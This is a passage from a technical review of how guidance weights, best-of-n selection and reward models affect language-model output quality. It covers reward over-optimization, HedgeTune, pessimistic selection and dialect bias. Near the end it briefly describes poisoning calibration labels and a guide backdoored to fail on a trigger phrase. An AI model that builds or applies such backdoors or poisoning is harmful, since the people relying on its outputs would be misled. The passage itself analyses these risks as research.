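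The program then adds the odd token to the text, and both the base model and the guide continue from it. Both were trained on text that people wrote, so their predictions are less reliable after a sequence that nobody would write, which makes another bad token more likely. The text can end up repeating a single word, as in PPLM's potato sample, which repeats "experiment" to the end.

A small rise in the error rate per token has a large effect over a long text. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of ruining an answer, 18% of answers fail. At 0.5%, 63% fail.

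*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) measured the collapse with a simple guide, a table of the word sequences in a body of text. With *Don Quixote* as the source, the base model's perplexity on the output was 43 without guidance, 21 at a weight of 0.1 and over 1,500 at 0.8. With news headlines, many small weights gave 900 to 1,700, and the highest gave 25,000 to 27,000. A guide built from research papers raised perplexity above 6,000 at a weight of only 0.15.

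Low perplexity can mean dull or repetitive text, so the drop in perplexity to 21 does not prove that a little guidance improved the prose. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several sample continuations. One that consists of repetitions has some of the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence that uses the word "carrot" in an unusual way has the highest. Still, values in the thousands are probably too high for unusual vocabulary alone to explain.

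### Why scoring tolerates more than writing

Looped transformers provide the clearest comparison between choosing an answer and writing one. They run a text through the same layers several times before predicting each token. The first pass gives a cruder prediction than the last, so the two can serve as the weak and strong predictions in the weighted contrastive formula without a second model.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* tried this at a range of weights. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, where the program only compares the probabilities of the answers supplied, accuracy improved over a wide range and peaked near w = 0.5. When the models wrote their own answers with greedy choice, only weights of about 0.2 to 0.3 worked well. These are the changes for Ouro-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, in percentage points:

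| Weight w | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| 0.8 | −8 | −10 |
| 1.0 | −20 | −22 |

Without guidance, the model scored 75.8% on GSM8K and 69.5% on HumanEval, so a weight of 1 reduced its correct answers by more than a quarter on both.

In multiple-choice scoring, the text of each option is fixed, so distorting the probability of one token doesn't change the tokens after it. The result changes only if the total distortion puts a different option first. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, w = 0.5 changed between 5.8% and 14.9% of the answers, depending on the model. When a model writes out a solution, it makes hundreds of choices, and each becomes part of the input for the next. A wrong number in the second line of a calculation can make the rest useless, even if every later step is correct.

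A weight above the range of 0.2 to 0.3 can still help, though. With random sampling, a weight of 0.5 raised accuracy from 61.9% to 70.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, for a version of the larger Ouro model trained to reason at length. Long reasoning may give a model more chances to correct a mistake, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

### Overshooting a close decision

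Accuracy can fall at high weights even without compounding errors. On an ARC-Challenge question about which natural disaster leaves a narrow path of destruction through a forest, Ouro-1.4B scored "an earthquake" very slightly above "a tornado" after its last pass. The score for "a tornado" had risen much faster between the first pass and the last, and extending that trend at w = 0.5 put the right answer first.

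A larger weight extends every such trend, including those that had already gone far enough. On the 20% of questions where Ouro-1.4B was least certain, guidance raised accuracy by 6.4 points at w = 0.5 but only 3.9 points at w = 1. Between those weights, the share of all answers that guidance changed rose from 6.6% to 9.0%, and some answers corrected at the smaller weight became wrong again at the larger one. Huginn, another looped model, similarly gained 7.3 points at w = 0.5 and 5.1 at w = 1.

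Part of the damage also comes from sharpening, which strengthens every preference without changing the order of the tokens. The contrast between the two passes can be split into a part proportional to the last pass's logits and a remainder. The proportional part sharpens the distribution as a lower temperature would, while the remainder changes which tokens rank highest. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending to a passage, the full contrast at w = 0.5 raised Ouro-1.4B's accuracy by 0.8 points, while the remainder alone raised it by 1.7. On ARC-Challenge, however, the sharpening helped.

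### Sweeps in masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blank positions. At each step, it predicts a token for every blank, and the program fills one or more of them, often those with the most confident predictions. The model then uses the new words to predict the remaining blanks. In the standard method, a token doesn't change once it is filled in, so an early mistake affects the words on both sides of it.

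*Commitment Before Realization* swept the weight of classifier-free guidance from 0 to 4 in LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters. The experiment covered 13 tasks with 200 prompts each, and 24 attempts per prompt at every weight. On seven of the tasks, a separate set of runs also measured perplexity under GPT-2. Three of the seven show the pattern:

| Task | Measure | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
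|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ten given words | Success | 38% | 64% | 69% | 73% | 63% |
| | Perplexity | 40 | 32 | 37 | 51 | 128 |
| Match a sentiment | Success | 59% | 67% | 65% | 64% | 58% |
| | Perplexity | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 132 |
| Keep to a length | Success | 33% | 88% | 79% | 81% | 57% |
| | Perplexity | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 1,364 |

Raising the weight from 2 to 4 made the text less fluent and less likely to follow the instruction. Perplexity was lowest at w = 0.5 on all seven tasks, and at w = 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum. Success at following the instruction peaked between w = 0.5 and w = 2, then fell. Weak guidance improved both measures compared with no guidance.

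In the length task, guidance can overshoot its target. Suppose an instruction asks for 20 words, and adding it to the prompt reduces the average answer from 60 words to 25. Guidance exaggerates this shortening, so a small weight may bring the average down to 20, but a large one pushes it below 20.

An instruction to avoid commas can't be overdone in this way. Success on that task kept rising, from 49% to 89%, until w reached 3.5.

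Averages can also hide harm to particular prompts. On a task that sets how often a keyword should appear, success was 84% both without guidance and at w = 4. Yet 27.5% of the prompts did clearly better at some weight, while 29% did clearly worse at w = 4 with no gain at other weights.

Stronger guidance does not always make text less fluent, at least over a moderate range. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026), raising the guidance scale from 1.0 to 2.5 increased the share of outputs in valid JSON, a strict data format, from 30.4% to 68.4%. Perplexity fell from 73.6 to 60.0, and a separate fluency score dropped slightly, from 39.4 to 35.8. The paper suggests that strong guidance prevents early format violations, which would otherwise need large, disruptive corrections later. Rigid formats are also predictable, so some of the fall in perplexity may reflect more regular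 text.

### How a guided text becomes incoherent

Guided text can also go wrong when the model fills several blanks at once to save time. The model predicts each blank separately, so two words can each be likely and still not fit together. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, studied this in diffusion models steered by a reward model. They looked at the two most confident positions at each step and counted a pair as incompatible if filling one made the proposed word for the other much less likely. With guidance, the average number of incompatible pairs per text rose from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of prompts with at least one rose from 58% to 90%.

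One prompt asked for the length of a line from (2, −2) to (10, 4). The correct answer is √(8² + 6²) = 10. A parallel method got this right without guidance. With guidance, it wrote 5² instead of 8², and the mistake carried through to the final answer. In another example, the guided model failed to expand "CPA" as "Certified Public Accountant".

The reward model scored the guided answer to the geometry problem −1.22 and the unguided answer 6.59. Guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise, so this failure differs from over-optimization, where the score keeps going up. Thaker and colleagues largely avoided it by computing the guide's signal once for a group of blanks but updating the base model's predictions after filling each blank. They did not vary the weight, so their counts show the combined effect of guidance and parallel filling rather than the effect of too high a weight.

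### Lowering the weight towards the end

In diffusion models, guidance often helps most in the early steps and does unnecessary damage in the later ones, although one might expect compounding errors to make early guidance the most dangerous.

*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) applied classifier-free guidance to a model that paraphrases questions. The model works with continuous vectors that represent words and converts them to words at the end. Late in generation, the predictions with and without the original question often lie close to the same word. The small difference between them is then mostly error, and guidance magnifies it.

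Buzzard compared a constant weight with one that fell steadily during generation. Quality, measured by overlap with human paraphrases, peaked at w = 1.5 with the constant weight. The falling schedule could start from a higher weight and reached a higher peak quality, but it was not better at every level of variety. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset. The program was also given the length of the correct paraphrase in advance, which raised all the scores.

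*Commitment Before Realization* went further and turned guidance off partway through generation. For each prompt, it looked for the earliest point where the base model could finish the text alone with little loss of success. This point typically came 16% to 42% of the way through, depending on the task, often while more than half of the positions were still blank. Prompts with no such point kept guidance to the end. Average success on each of the 13 tasks was no more than 2.4 percentage points below its level with full guidance at w = 2. On the sentiment task, it rose from 67% to 71%.

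Switching guidance off also made the text more fluent, as measured by perplexity, on 11 of the 12 tasks where the comparison was possible. In new runs on 905 prompts with a known switching point, perplexity fell from 123 with full guidance to 85, but success also fell, from 93% to 82%. The paper attributes the gap in success mainly to how the prompts were selected, which inflated the full-guidance figure.

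The paper's theory explains why late guidance can cost fluency without improving success. For a small weight, the gain from one guided step is approximately

w × covariance between the guidance signal and the chance of eventual success

taken over the possible next states of the text. The gain is positive if the signal favours states from which the base model is more likely to succeed. Once all the likely next states have the same chance of success, the covariance is zero and guidance cannot help, although it can still replace a natural word with an awkward one. The formula becomes unreliable as w grows, so it does not predict where the collapse at high weights begins.

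*Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) trains a separate policy to set the weight at each step instead of choosing a schedule by hand. It notes that in earlier work, stronger control often made the text repeat itself or drift from its intended meaning.

### Less variety between attempts

A high weight can leave a text fluent and correct but reduce variety too much. Suppose two wordings are about equally good, and the base model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% while the weak prediction gives them 50% each. The weighted contrastive formula raises the first wording to 69% at w = 1 and 88% at w = 4. Over a long text, many such choices make repeated attempts look alike. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, that large weights in this multiplicative form amplify patterns that are already likely under the model.

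In one of Buzzard's examples, a user has forgotten a Gmail password. Without guidance, the model's five paraphrases of the user's question all differed, though several contained broken words such as "youril". At w = 1.5, three of the five read "how do i reset gmail password?" The most garbled paraphrases came at w = −0.5, which moved the model away from the user's question. In this experiment, moderate guidance made the text more coherent but less varied.

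This loss of variety is probably why guidance lowered the 100-attempt success rate in Sanchez and colleagues' programming tests. But guidance does not always lower success over multiple attempts. With Looped-Qwen3, a version of a Qwen model that repeats some of its layers, guidance lowered the rate of solving AIME 2024 problems in one attempt from 64.8% to 61.9% but raised the rate for ten attempts from 82.9% to 86.2%. The ten-attempt gain is about one problem out of 30.

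*How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) also reports better quality at the same level of variety. It studies models that gradually turn random noise into text, and a small added component supplies the weak prediction.

Repetition within a single text is a separate problem, which contrastive guidance can reduce. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (Zheng and Li, 2026) obtains the weak prediction from the same model by leaving out the most recent token. This prediction depends more on general patterns than on the immediate context, so subtracting it penalises generic continuations. On Wikipedia text, Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding had a four-token repetition rate of 35.8% without guidance. Guidance lowered the rate to 33.7% at w = 0.1, 25.3% at 0.2 and 20.4% at 0.3.

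### Why some models tolerate larger weights

Zheng and Li also found that the best weight depended on the model. They averaged accuracy over tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following. Qwen3-1.7B did best at w = 0.2 and declined slowly at higher weights, while Qwen3-8B stayed stable or improved up to w = 0.7. Zheng and Li suggest that larger models have more refined internal representations and can use a stronger contrast.

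The averages hide differences between tasks. On HumanEval, Qwen3-8B scored 63.4% without guidance, 68.3% at w = 0.1 and 64.6% at w = 0.5, so most of its programming gain had disappeared well before the weight reached 0.7. The standard errors are nearly four points, so that decline could be due to chance. All of these runs used a plausibility constraint, and a weight of 0.7 might be much less safe without it.

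Model size alone does not explain how high a weight a model can tolerate. In O'Brien and Lewis's tests, the 65-billion-parameter model was the only one of four to score below its unguided level at w = 1. Their weak model always had 1.5 billion parameters, so the gap between the two predictions probably grew with the size of the strong model, and a wider gap makes a given weight move the output further. Zheng and Li get the weak prediction from the same model as the strong one, which may keep the gap smaller as models grow.

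The looped models loosely fit this explanation. Huginn's first and last passes gave different answers on 51% of the ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 40% for Ouro-1.4B, and the weights selected for writing were 0.2 for Huginn and 0.3 for Ouro-1.4B. But Yang and colleagues used each model as its own guide, and their largest Qwen3 model still lost accuracy at a weight that didn't change the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter one. A weight that works for one model should therefore be tested again on another, even within the same family.

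### Unequal harm across dialects

A single average can also hide that guidance damages some people's language more than others'. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested techniques that steer models away from toxic text. They gave the models prompts that were in different dialects or mentioned different groups, then assessed the continuations with automatic measures and human judges. Detoxification made the models worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority identities.

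Xu and colleagues traced the problem to accidental patterns in the training data. If harmless posts in a dialect are labelled "toxic" too often, a guide can learn to penalise the dialect along with the abuse.

Suppose such a guide scores a harmless dialect word 1 logit lower than its standard equivalent. Guidance reduces the odds of the dialect word by a factor of 2.7 at w = 1, 20 at w = 3 and 148 at w = 5. The penalties add up across a sentence, so with five such words, even w = 1 reduces the odds of the dialect version relative to the standard one by a factor of 148. A user who writes in the dialect may get a reply in a different style, or an incoherent one because the guide penalises every natural continuation.

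The 2021 experiments used models that are now very old, but newer tests still find dialect bias in models that could serve as guides. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) asked six language models to label the sentiment of posts in African American English and in Standard American English. To limit the effect of translation errors, it compared two African American English versions of each post and kept only the posts whose two versions received the same label. Even then, the predicted sentiment changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of the posts, depending on the model. The share was over a third for Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1. If one of these models guided another towards positive text, its signal would depend partly on dialect.

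*Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African American Language in reward models.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards can reduce differences between dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version whose safeguards had been removed, using only prompts in African American English. Without the safeguards, accuracy was only 1% lower, but a readability score was 11% higher, meaning that the explanations were simpler. The paper concludes that the safeguards had restrained the model's tendency to adapt its style to the dialect. But without prompts in other dialects, the comparison can't rule out that the altered model wrote more plainly for everyone. The safeguards were also built in by training, so the result does not show how a larger guidance weight would affect the dialect.

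## Imperfect rewards and the choice of a fixed weight

Guided text can get worse while staying fluent. A reward model's score, the proxy reward, stands in for the true reward, which is the quality people want, such as a correct or helpful answer. Raising the proxy usually raises the true reward at first. In over-optimization, which many papers call reward hacking, the true reward then falls while the proxy keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy will not notice the decline.

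Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, show this on the GSM8K school maths problems. They collected 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems from three language models and selected among them with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters. As they selected from more answers, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising, but the share of them that were correct peaked and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall. It adds that reward models are known to favour certain formats and surface patterns that don't make an answer more correct.

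The highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrated, because choosing the highest score favors answers with errors that raise their scores. But overrating alone does not lower quality. If quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the top answer is worse than its score suggests but still better than average. The true reward falls only when the highest-scoring answers are worse than those ranked somewhat lower.

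### Selecting among whole answers

Over-optimization is easiest to study when the reward selects among finished answers. In best-of-n sampling, the base model generates n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The number n plays the role of the guidance weight. With n = 1 there is no guidance, and increasing n moves the output further towards high scores.

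Soft best-of-n adds an explicit weight w. The program draws one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(w × reward). If three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, each has a one-in-three chance at w = 0. At w = 1, the chances are 4%, 11% and 84%. As w grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. When n is large, the method approximates the reward-tilted distribution.

Neither method can return an answer that the base model did not write. If the base model writes a harmful answer one time in 1,000, the chance that 16 answers include at least one is 1.6%, so no reward model can raise the rate of harmful answers above that. This limit rises with the number of answers, and is over 99% for 5,000.

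### The turning-point theorem

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe each answer by its proxy percentile, its rank among the base model's answers. Best-of-n returns an answer at percentile u with density n × u^(n − 1). In their toy example, the true reward is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), so it rises up to about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the top. Their formulas give these averages:

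| n | Proxy percentile | True reward (maximum 1) | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 92 | 0.68 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.27 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.03 | 5.91 |

Best-of-1,000 does worse than no selection, even though its divergence for a whole answer is far below the 41 nats that the potato example would reach over 100 tokens.

The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues concerns the average true reward as the method's parameter increases. It has three conditions:

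1. Raising the parameter always raises the odds of a higher-ranked answer against a lower-ranked one. The technical name for this is strict total positivity of order 2.
2. The rate at which an answer's log probability changes with the parameter is continuous and increases with the answer's percentile. For best-of-n, this rate is 1/n + ln u.
3. The true reward is bounded and never negative.

The conclusion is that the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. This allows four patterns:

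- Monotonic improvement: the true reward keeps rising.
- Reward hacking: it rises, then falls.
- Reward grokking: it falls, then rises.
- Immediate decline: any selection makes it worse.

Over-optimization is only one of the four cases, although the paper calls the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". If the true reward changes smoothly with proxy rank, the result at very large n depends on whether that reward is rising or falling at the top of the ranking.

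The first two conditions hold for best-of-n and for Best-of-Poisson, a variant by Khalaf and colleagues that draws n at random. They state that the guarantee does not extend to soft best-of-n.

The third condition is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 0 below the 50th proxy percentile, 1 from the 50th to the 95th, 0 from the 95th to the 99.95th, and 1 above that. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.45 at n = 1, 0.75 at n = 4, 0.05 at n = 100 and 0.92 at n = 5,000, so it turns twice as n grows. The proof relies on a result about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but the function it averages changes with n. The conclusion holds if the true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy rank rises. That is plausible for many reward models, but it needs checking against data.

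### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the turning point using answers that have both a proxy and a true score. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Convert each answer's proxy score to a percentile u.
2. For a trial value of n, multiply each answer's true reward by (1/n + ln u) × n × u^(n − 1), and add up the results. The sum estimates how fast the average true reward changes as n increases.
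3. Search for the value of n at which the sum is zero, and round it to a whole number.

In the toy example, the zero is at about n = 12.5. At that point, increasing n makes answers above the 92nd percentile more likely and all others less likely, and the gain from the first group cancels the loss from the second. For soft best-of-n, the program fixes n and searches for the weight w at which a higher proxy rank is no longer associated with a higher true reward among the selected answers.

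A zero is the best setting only if the true reward rises before it and falls after it. In the grokking pattern, the zero is the worst setting, so a careful user would also compare the result with n = 1 and the largest n their compute budget allows.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They used a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy was the same score except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed it. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned weight achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n when n was roughly 50 or more.

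A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The proxies were small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. When over-optimization appeared, tuning found the peak for best-of-n, and soft best-of-n with a tuned weight reached the same peak and then stayed almost level as n grew. Some proxies made the answers worse from the start, so the right setting was n = 1 or w = 0. With noisy labels, some runs showed the grokking pattern. The "true" reward was again a reward model trained on human preferences, so these experiments show that tuning can recover agreement with a better scorer, but they don't test agreement with people directly.

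### Choosing n from fewer true scores

HedgeTune needs a true score for every sampled answer, but the method of Schweisthal and colleagues needs only one per prompt, such as a user's rating of the answer they received. The method uses additional unrated answers to estimate where the rated one ranks. Best-of-256 would return an answer at the 99th percentile about 20 times as often as the base model does, so that answer's rating gets a weight of about 20. A median answer would almost never win, so its rating gets a weight near zero. The method then combines these reweighted ratings with predicted ones and corrects the errors in the predictions.

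When n is large, few answers rank high enough to count, so the estimates become imprecise. In a simulation, the average width of a 95% confidence interval grew from 0.052 at n = 8 to 0.455 at n = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a cautious rule that uses a larger n only if the lower confidence limit on its improvement over n = 1 is above zero. They prove that, with enough data, the chosen n is no worse than n = 1 with a probability that the user sets in advance, such as 95%. The guarantee applies to average quality and does not prevent harm on particular prompts. In GSM8K experiments with a strong base model and a weak reward model, this rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimate.

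### Pessimistic selection

Another approach is to distrust high scores on rare answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's ordinary answers. Best-of-n can make a badly scored answer up to n times as likely, so the average error on the selected answers can be as large as √n times the original error. If the original error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.5 at n = 100. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows at about this rate.

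Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for

guided probability = base probability × max(0, w × (reward − cutoff))

where the cutoff makes the probabilities sum to one. (Their beta is 1/w.) The program estimates the cutoff from a batch of answers. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the reward, whereas in the reward-tilted distribution it grows exponentially.

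Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a reward of 1, and all the others are good and get 0.6. Best-of-5,000 returns a bad answer more than 99% of the time. At w = 10, exponential tilting returns a bad answer 5% of the time, and the pessimistic rule does so 0.5% of the time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic rule can't multiply an answer's probability by more than 1 + w, or 11 here, even if someone has tampered with the reward model. Exponential tilting could multiply it by as much as 22,000.

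Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed w, generating more answers cannot push the expected true reward below a certain level, though the reward can still fall to that level from an earlier peak. The best w depends on the reward model's error and on how often the base model writes good answers, and a user may know neither.

They compared the method with best-of-8,192, using a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-Mini, to write the answers. These are the percentage changes in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model:

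| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The margins of error are about one point. Pessimism clearly prevented harm from the weakest reward model but gave no advantage with the two strongest. Many differences on the other benchmarks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best w but did not tune n for best-of-n.

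Pessimism can also suppress good answers, because a rare answer with a high score may really be excellent. If the one-in-1,000 answer in the example above were a brilliant proof, the pessimistic rule would return it only 0.5% of the time. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that pessimistic methods often miss high-quality answers for this reason. Their method estimates how common extreme rewards are for each prompt and adjusts the degree of pessimism accordingly.

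The choice of measure matters too. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge answers by how often they win pairwise comparisons instead of by average true reward. Best-of-n is still prone to over-optimization by this measure, but they give a variant that provably is not and prove that earlier approaches are suboptimal.

Pessimism can also fail completely. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a learner that scores each answer by its lowest value under any reward function consistent with the data. If no answer scores well under all these functions, every candidate can score zero, and the learner then has no way to pick a good one.

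### Reshaping the reward

A developer can also change the reward before applying the weight. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a politically neutral answer from a model that gives left-leaning answers 90% of the time. The user values a neutral answer at 2 and a left-leaning answer at 1. With these values as rewards and w = 1, the model answers neutrally only 23% of the time. Replacing them with 3 and 0 raises this to 69%.

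With only two answers, this is the same as tripling w. With many answers the two differ, because a larger weight would increasingly favour the few with extreme scores. Wang and colleagues prove that, if rewards must lie between 0 and a cap B, the best choice gives B to every answer whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value of the resulting answers, which in the example is 1.69, between the values of the two answers. The cap also limits how far guidance can move the model.

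In practice, the threshold method estimates the threshold from ten sampled answers per prompt and uses a smooth step instead of a sharp one. Adding it to ARGS, the token-by-token reward method, raised the average reward from 3.23 to 3.33 in one setting and from 2.97 to 3.29 in another. Cutting off high rewards was less reliable. In a test with controlled decoding, it gave 2.96, compared with 3.10 for the original reward and 3.37 for the threshold method.

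GPT-4 rated the reshaped version better than or equal to the unshaped one in 67% of comparisons on average. Ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would also reach 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties. The theory also assumes that the learned reward correctly reflects what the user wants. If a bad answer scores above the threshold by mistake, it gets the full bonus.

### Learning a weight for each guide

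SLOP, the method by Wang and colleagues that allows negative weights, learns a separate weight for the base model and for each guide. The base model writes several candidate answers. The program multiplies each model's score for a candidate by that model's weight, adds the results, and draws a candidate as in soft best-of-n. The weights all start at 1, and the program adjusts them step by step to raise the average true reward on a small calibration set. The weights then stay fixed, and the program needs no more true scores.

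A simple case shows why a weight might become negative. Suppose a guide gives one point to one of four options, is right with probability a, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, independently of the base model. By Bayes' rule, its choice should multiply the odds of that option against any other by 3a / (1 − a). The ideal weight is the logarithm of this factor:

| Guide's accuracy | Factor | Ideal weight |
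|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 1.95 |
| 25% (chance) | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1/3 | −1.10 |

A guide that is wrong more often than chance still provides information, because its choice is probably one to avoid. But with four options, even a guide that is always wrong rules out only one, so it is less useful than a guide that is always right.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images. They guided the base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a synthetic reward whose accuracy they could set from 0 to 100%. They used 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 others for testing. The base model alone scored 63.4% with sampling and 66.1% with greedy decoding.

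When the guide's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the chance level for questions with two to five options, its learned weight became negative and the combination outperformed the base model. When negative weights were not allowed, the guide's weight fell to zero and the combination kept the base model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe the method as essentially HedgeTune when the base model's weight is fixed at 1 and the guide's weight cannot be negative.

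A second experiment used four small language models on GSM8K. One model wrote up to 200 answers per problem, and all four scored them by average log probability per token. Calibration again used 200 problems, leaving 1,119 for testing. Each column of the table gives the learned weights when one model writes the answers, with that model's accuracy on its own in brackets:

| Weight on the scores of | Gemma-3 writes (43.7%) | Qwen2 writes (44.1%) | Qwen3 writes (63.6%) | Phi-3.5 writes (81.5%) |
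|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | −0.04 | −9.44 | −3.55 | 4.65 |
| Qwen2 | 2.55 | −2.36 | 12.7 | 6.81 |
| Qwen3 | 10.2 | 1.94 | 17.0 | 6.12 |
| Phi-3.5 | 33.9 | 35.0 | 17.1 | 8.82 |

The learned combination tended to beat best-of-n based on any single model's scores or on the plain sum of the models' scores. Its accuracy also rose more steadily as the number of answers grew. No method helped much when Phi-3.5, the strongest model, wrote the answers.

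Gemma-3's accuracy of 43.7% is far above chance when the answer can be any number, so its weight of −9.44 does not mean that it is reliably wrong. Subtracting its score probably removes preferences that weak and strong models share, as contrastive decoding does.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are a proof of concept. The guide in the first experiment was artificial, the models were small, and each calibration set came from the same benchmark as the test questions. A negative weight is also less promising for open-ended text. When Yang and colleagues subtracted a deliberately wrong model on GSM8K, accuracy fell sharply.

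### What calibration assumes

HedgeTune and SLOP both assume that the scores they use as ground truth are correct. Random errors in those scores do limited damage. For example, if a guide answers two-option questions correctly 80% of the time and a tenth of the calibration labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 74%. The weight calculated from that accuracy is 1.05 instead of the ideal 1.39, so the error is only on the side of being too cautious.

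Systematic mistakes are more serious. If the scorer and the guide both score long answers too highly, calibration will count the guide's bias in its favour. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or a larger reward model as the true scorer when human ratings are unavailable, but such a scorer may well share the guide's errors. Someone who can flip all the calibration labels can make an 80% accurate guide appear 20% accurate, so it gets a negative weight and steers the model towards wrong answers.

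A set of 200 examples also leaves some uncertainty about the weight's sign. A guide with a measured accuracy of 36% where chance is 40% may be uninformative, since the margin of error is about seven points. A negative weight would then only add noise.

The other assumption is that the guide will behave in use as it did during calibration. Suppose a guide is right on only 10% of two-option questions. If the base model gives both options equal probability, a negative weight makes it choose the option the guide disfavors, which is right 90% of the time. If someone then repairs the guide so that it is right 90% of the time, the same weight makes the combination right only 10% of the time. Forbidding negative weights would have prevented this failure, but it would also have ruled out the earlier gain. Restricting the weight's sign does not help, however, when a guide receives a high positive weight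 in calibration and later goes wrong. An attacker could build such a guide, for instance by making it go wrong only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt.

Even a routine update to the reward model can change the best setting. In experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, the pattern varied with the amount and quality of the proxy's training data, so a developer who retrains a reward model should calibrate again. The turning point can also differ between prompts, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where over-optimization begins, especially for a single prompt.

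### When more guidance makes an agent hallucinate

The best weight can vary even within a single task. Wang and colleagues apply the log-odds formula to agent tasks where the agent has limited evidence. A higher weight should reduce hallucination if the guide favours well-grounded behaviour by rewarding the agent for checking the evidence or admitting uncertainty, but should increase it if the guide rewards detail, confidence or obedience whatever the evidence shows.

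They tested this with an agent that analysed charts, increasing the number of guidance steps instead of a numerical weight. With misaligned guidance, the hallucination rate rose from 0.20 to nearly 0.90. With aligned guidance, it stayed near 0.35 however many steps they added, and a random mix of the two produced rates in between. The experiment supports the prediction of harm much better than the prediction of benefit.

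In a separate simulation, an agent had to reach a total of 100 by choosing among actions of different sizes. With aligned guidance, the agent succeeded more often as more actions became available, but with misaligned guidance it did worse than it would have by choosing at random from the same actions.

The formula applies to one step of a task at a time, and the same guide can agree with the evidence at one step and contradict it at the next. This can happen, for example, when a model has been told to give exact figures and then has to read a chart without labels. A fixed weight applies the same strength at both steps, so raising it to strengthen the good advice also strengthens the bad advice.

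## Adaptive weights based on confidence

A fixed weight applies the same strength of guidance to every token, including the many that the base model would have chosen correctly without it. An adaptive weight varies by token. One common kind depends on the base model's confidence, applying strong guidance when confidence is low and none when it is high.

Guidance changes a choice only if it outweighs the base model's preference, so a moderate weight mostly affects close decisions. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, a weight of 0.5 raised accuracy on the least certain fifth of HellaSwag questions by 3.7 points for Ouro-1.4B and 7.3 points for Ouro-2.6B. No other fifth gained more than 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues likewise found that guidance helped Qwen3-8B on its low-confidence tokens and hurt it on the others. Withholding guidance from confident tokens should therefore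 sacrifice little accuracy when the guide is good and prevent some harm when it is bad.

### Measuring the base model's confidence

Programs read a model's confidence from its predicted probabilities. Some use the probability of the top token, some use the gap between the top two tokens, and some use entropy. To compute entropy, the program multiplies each token's probability by minus its natural logarithm and adds up the results. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The three measures can disagree, as these invented predictions show:

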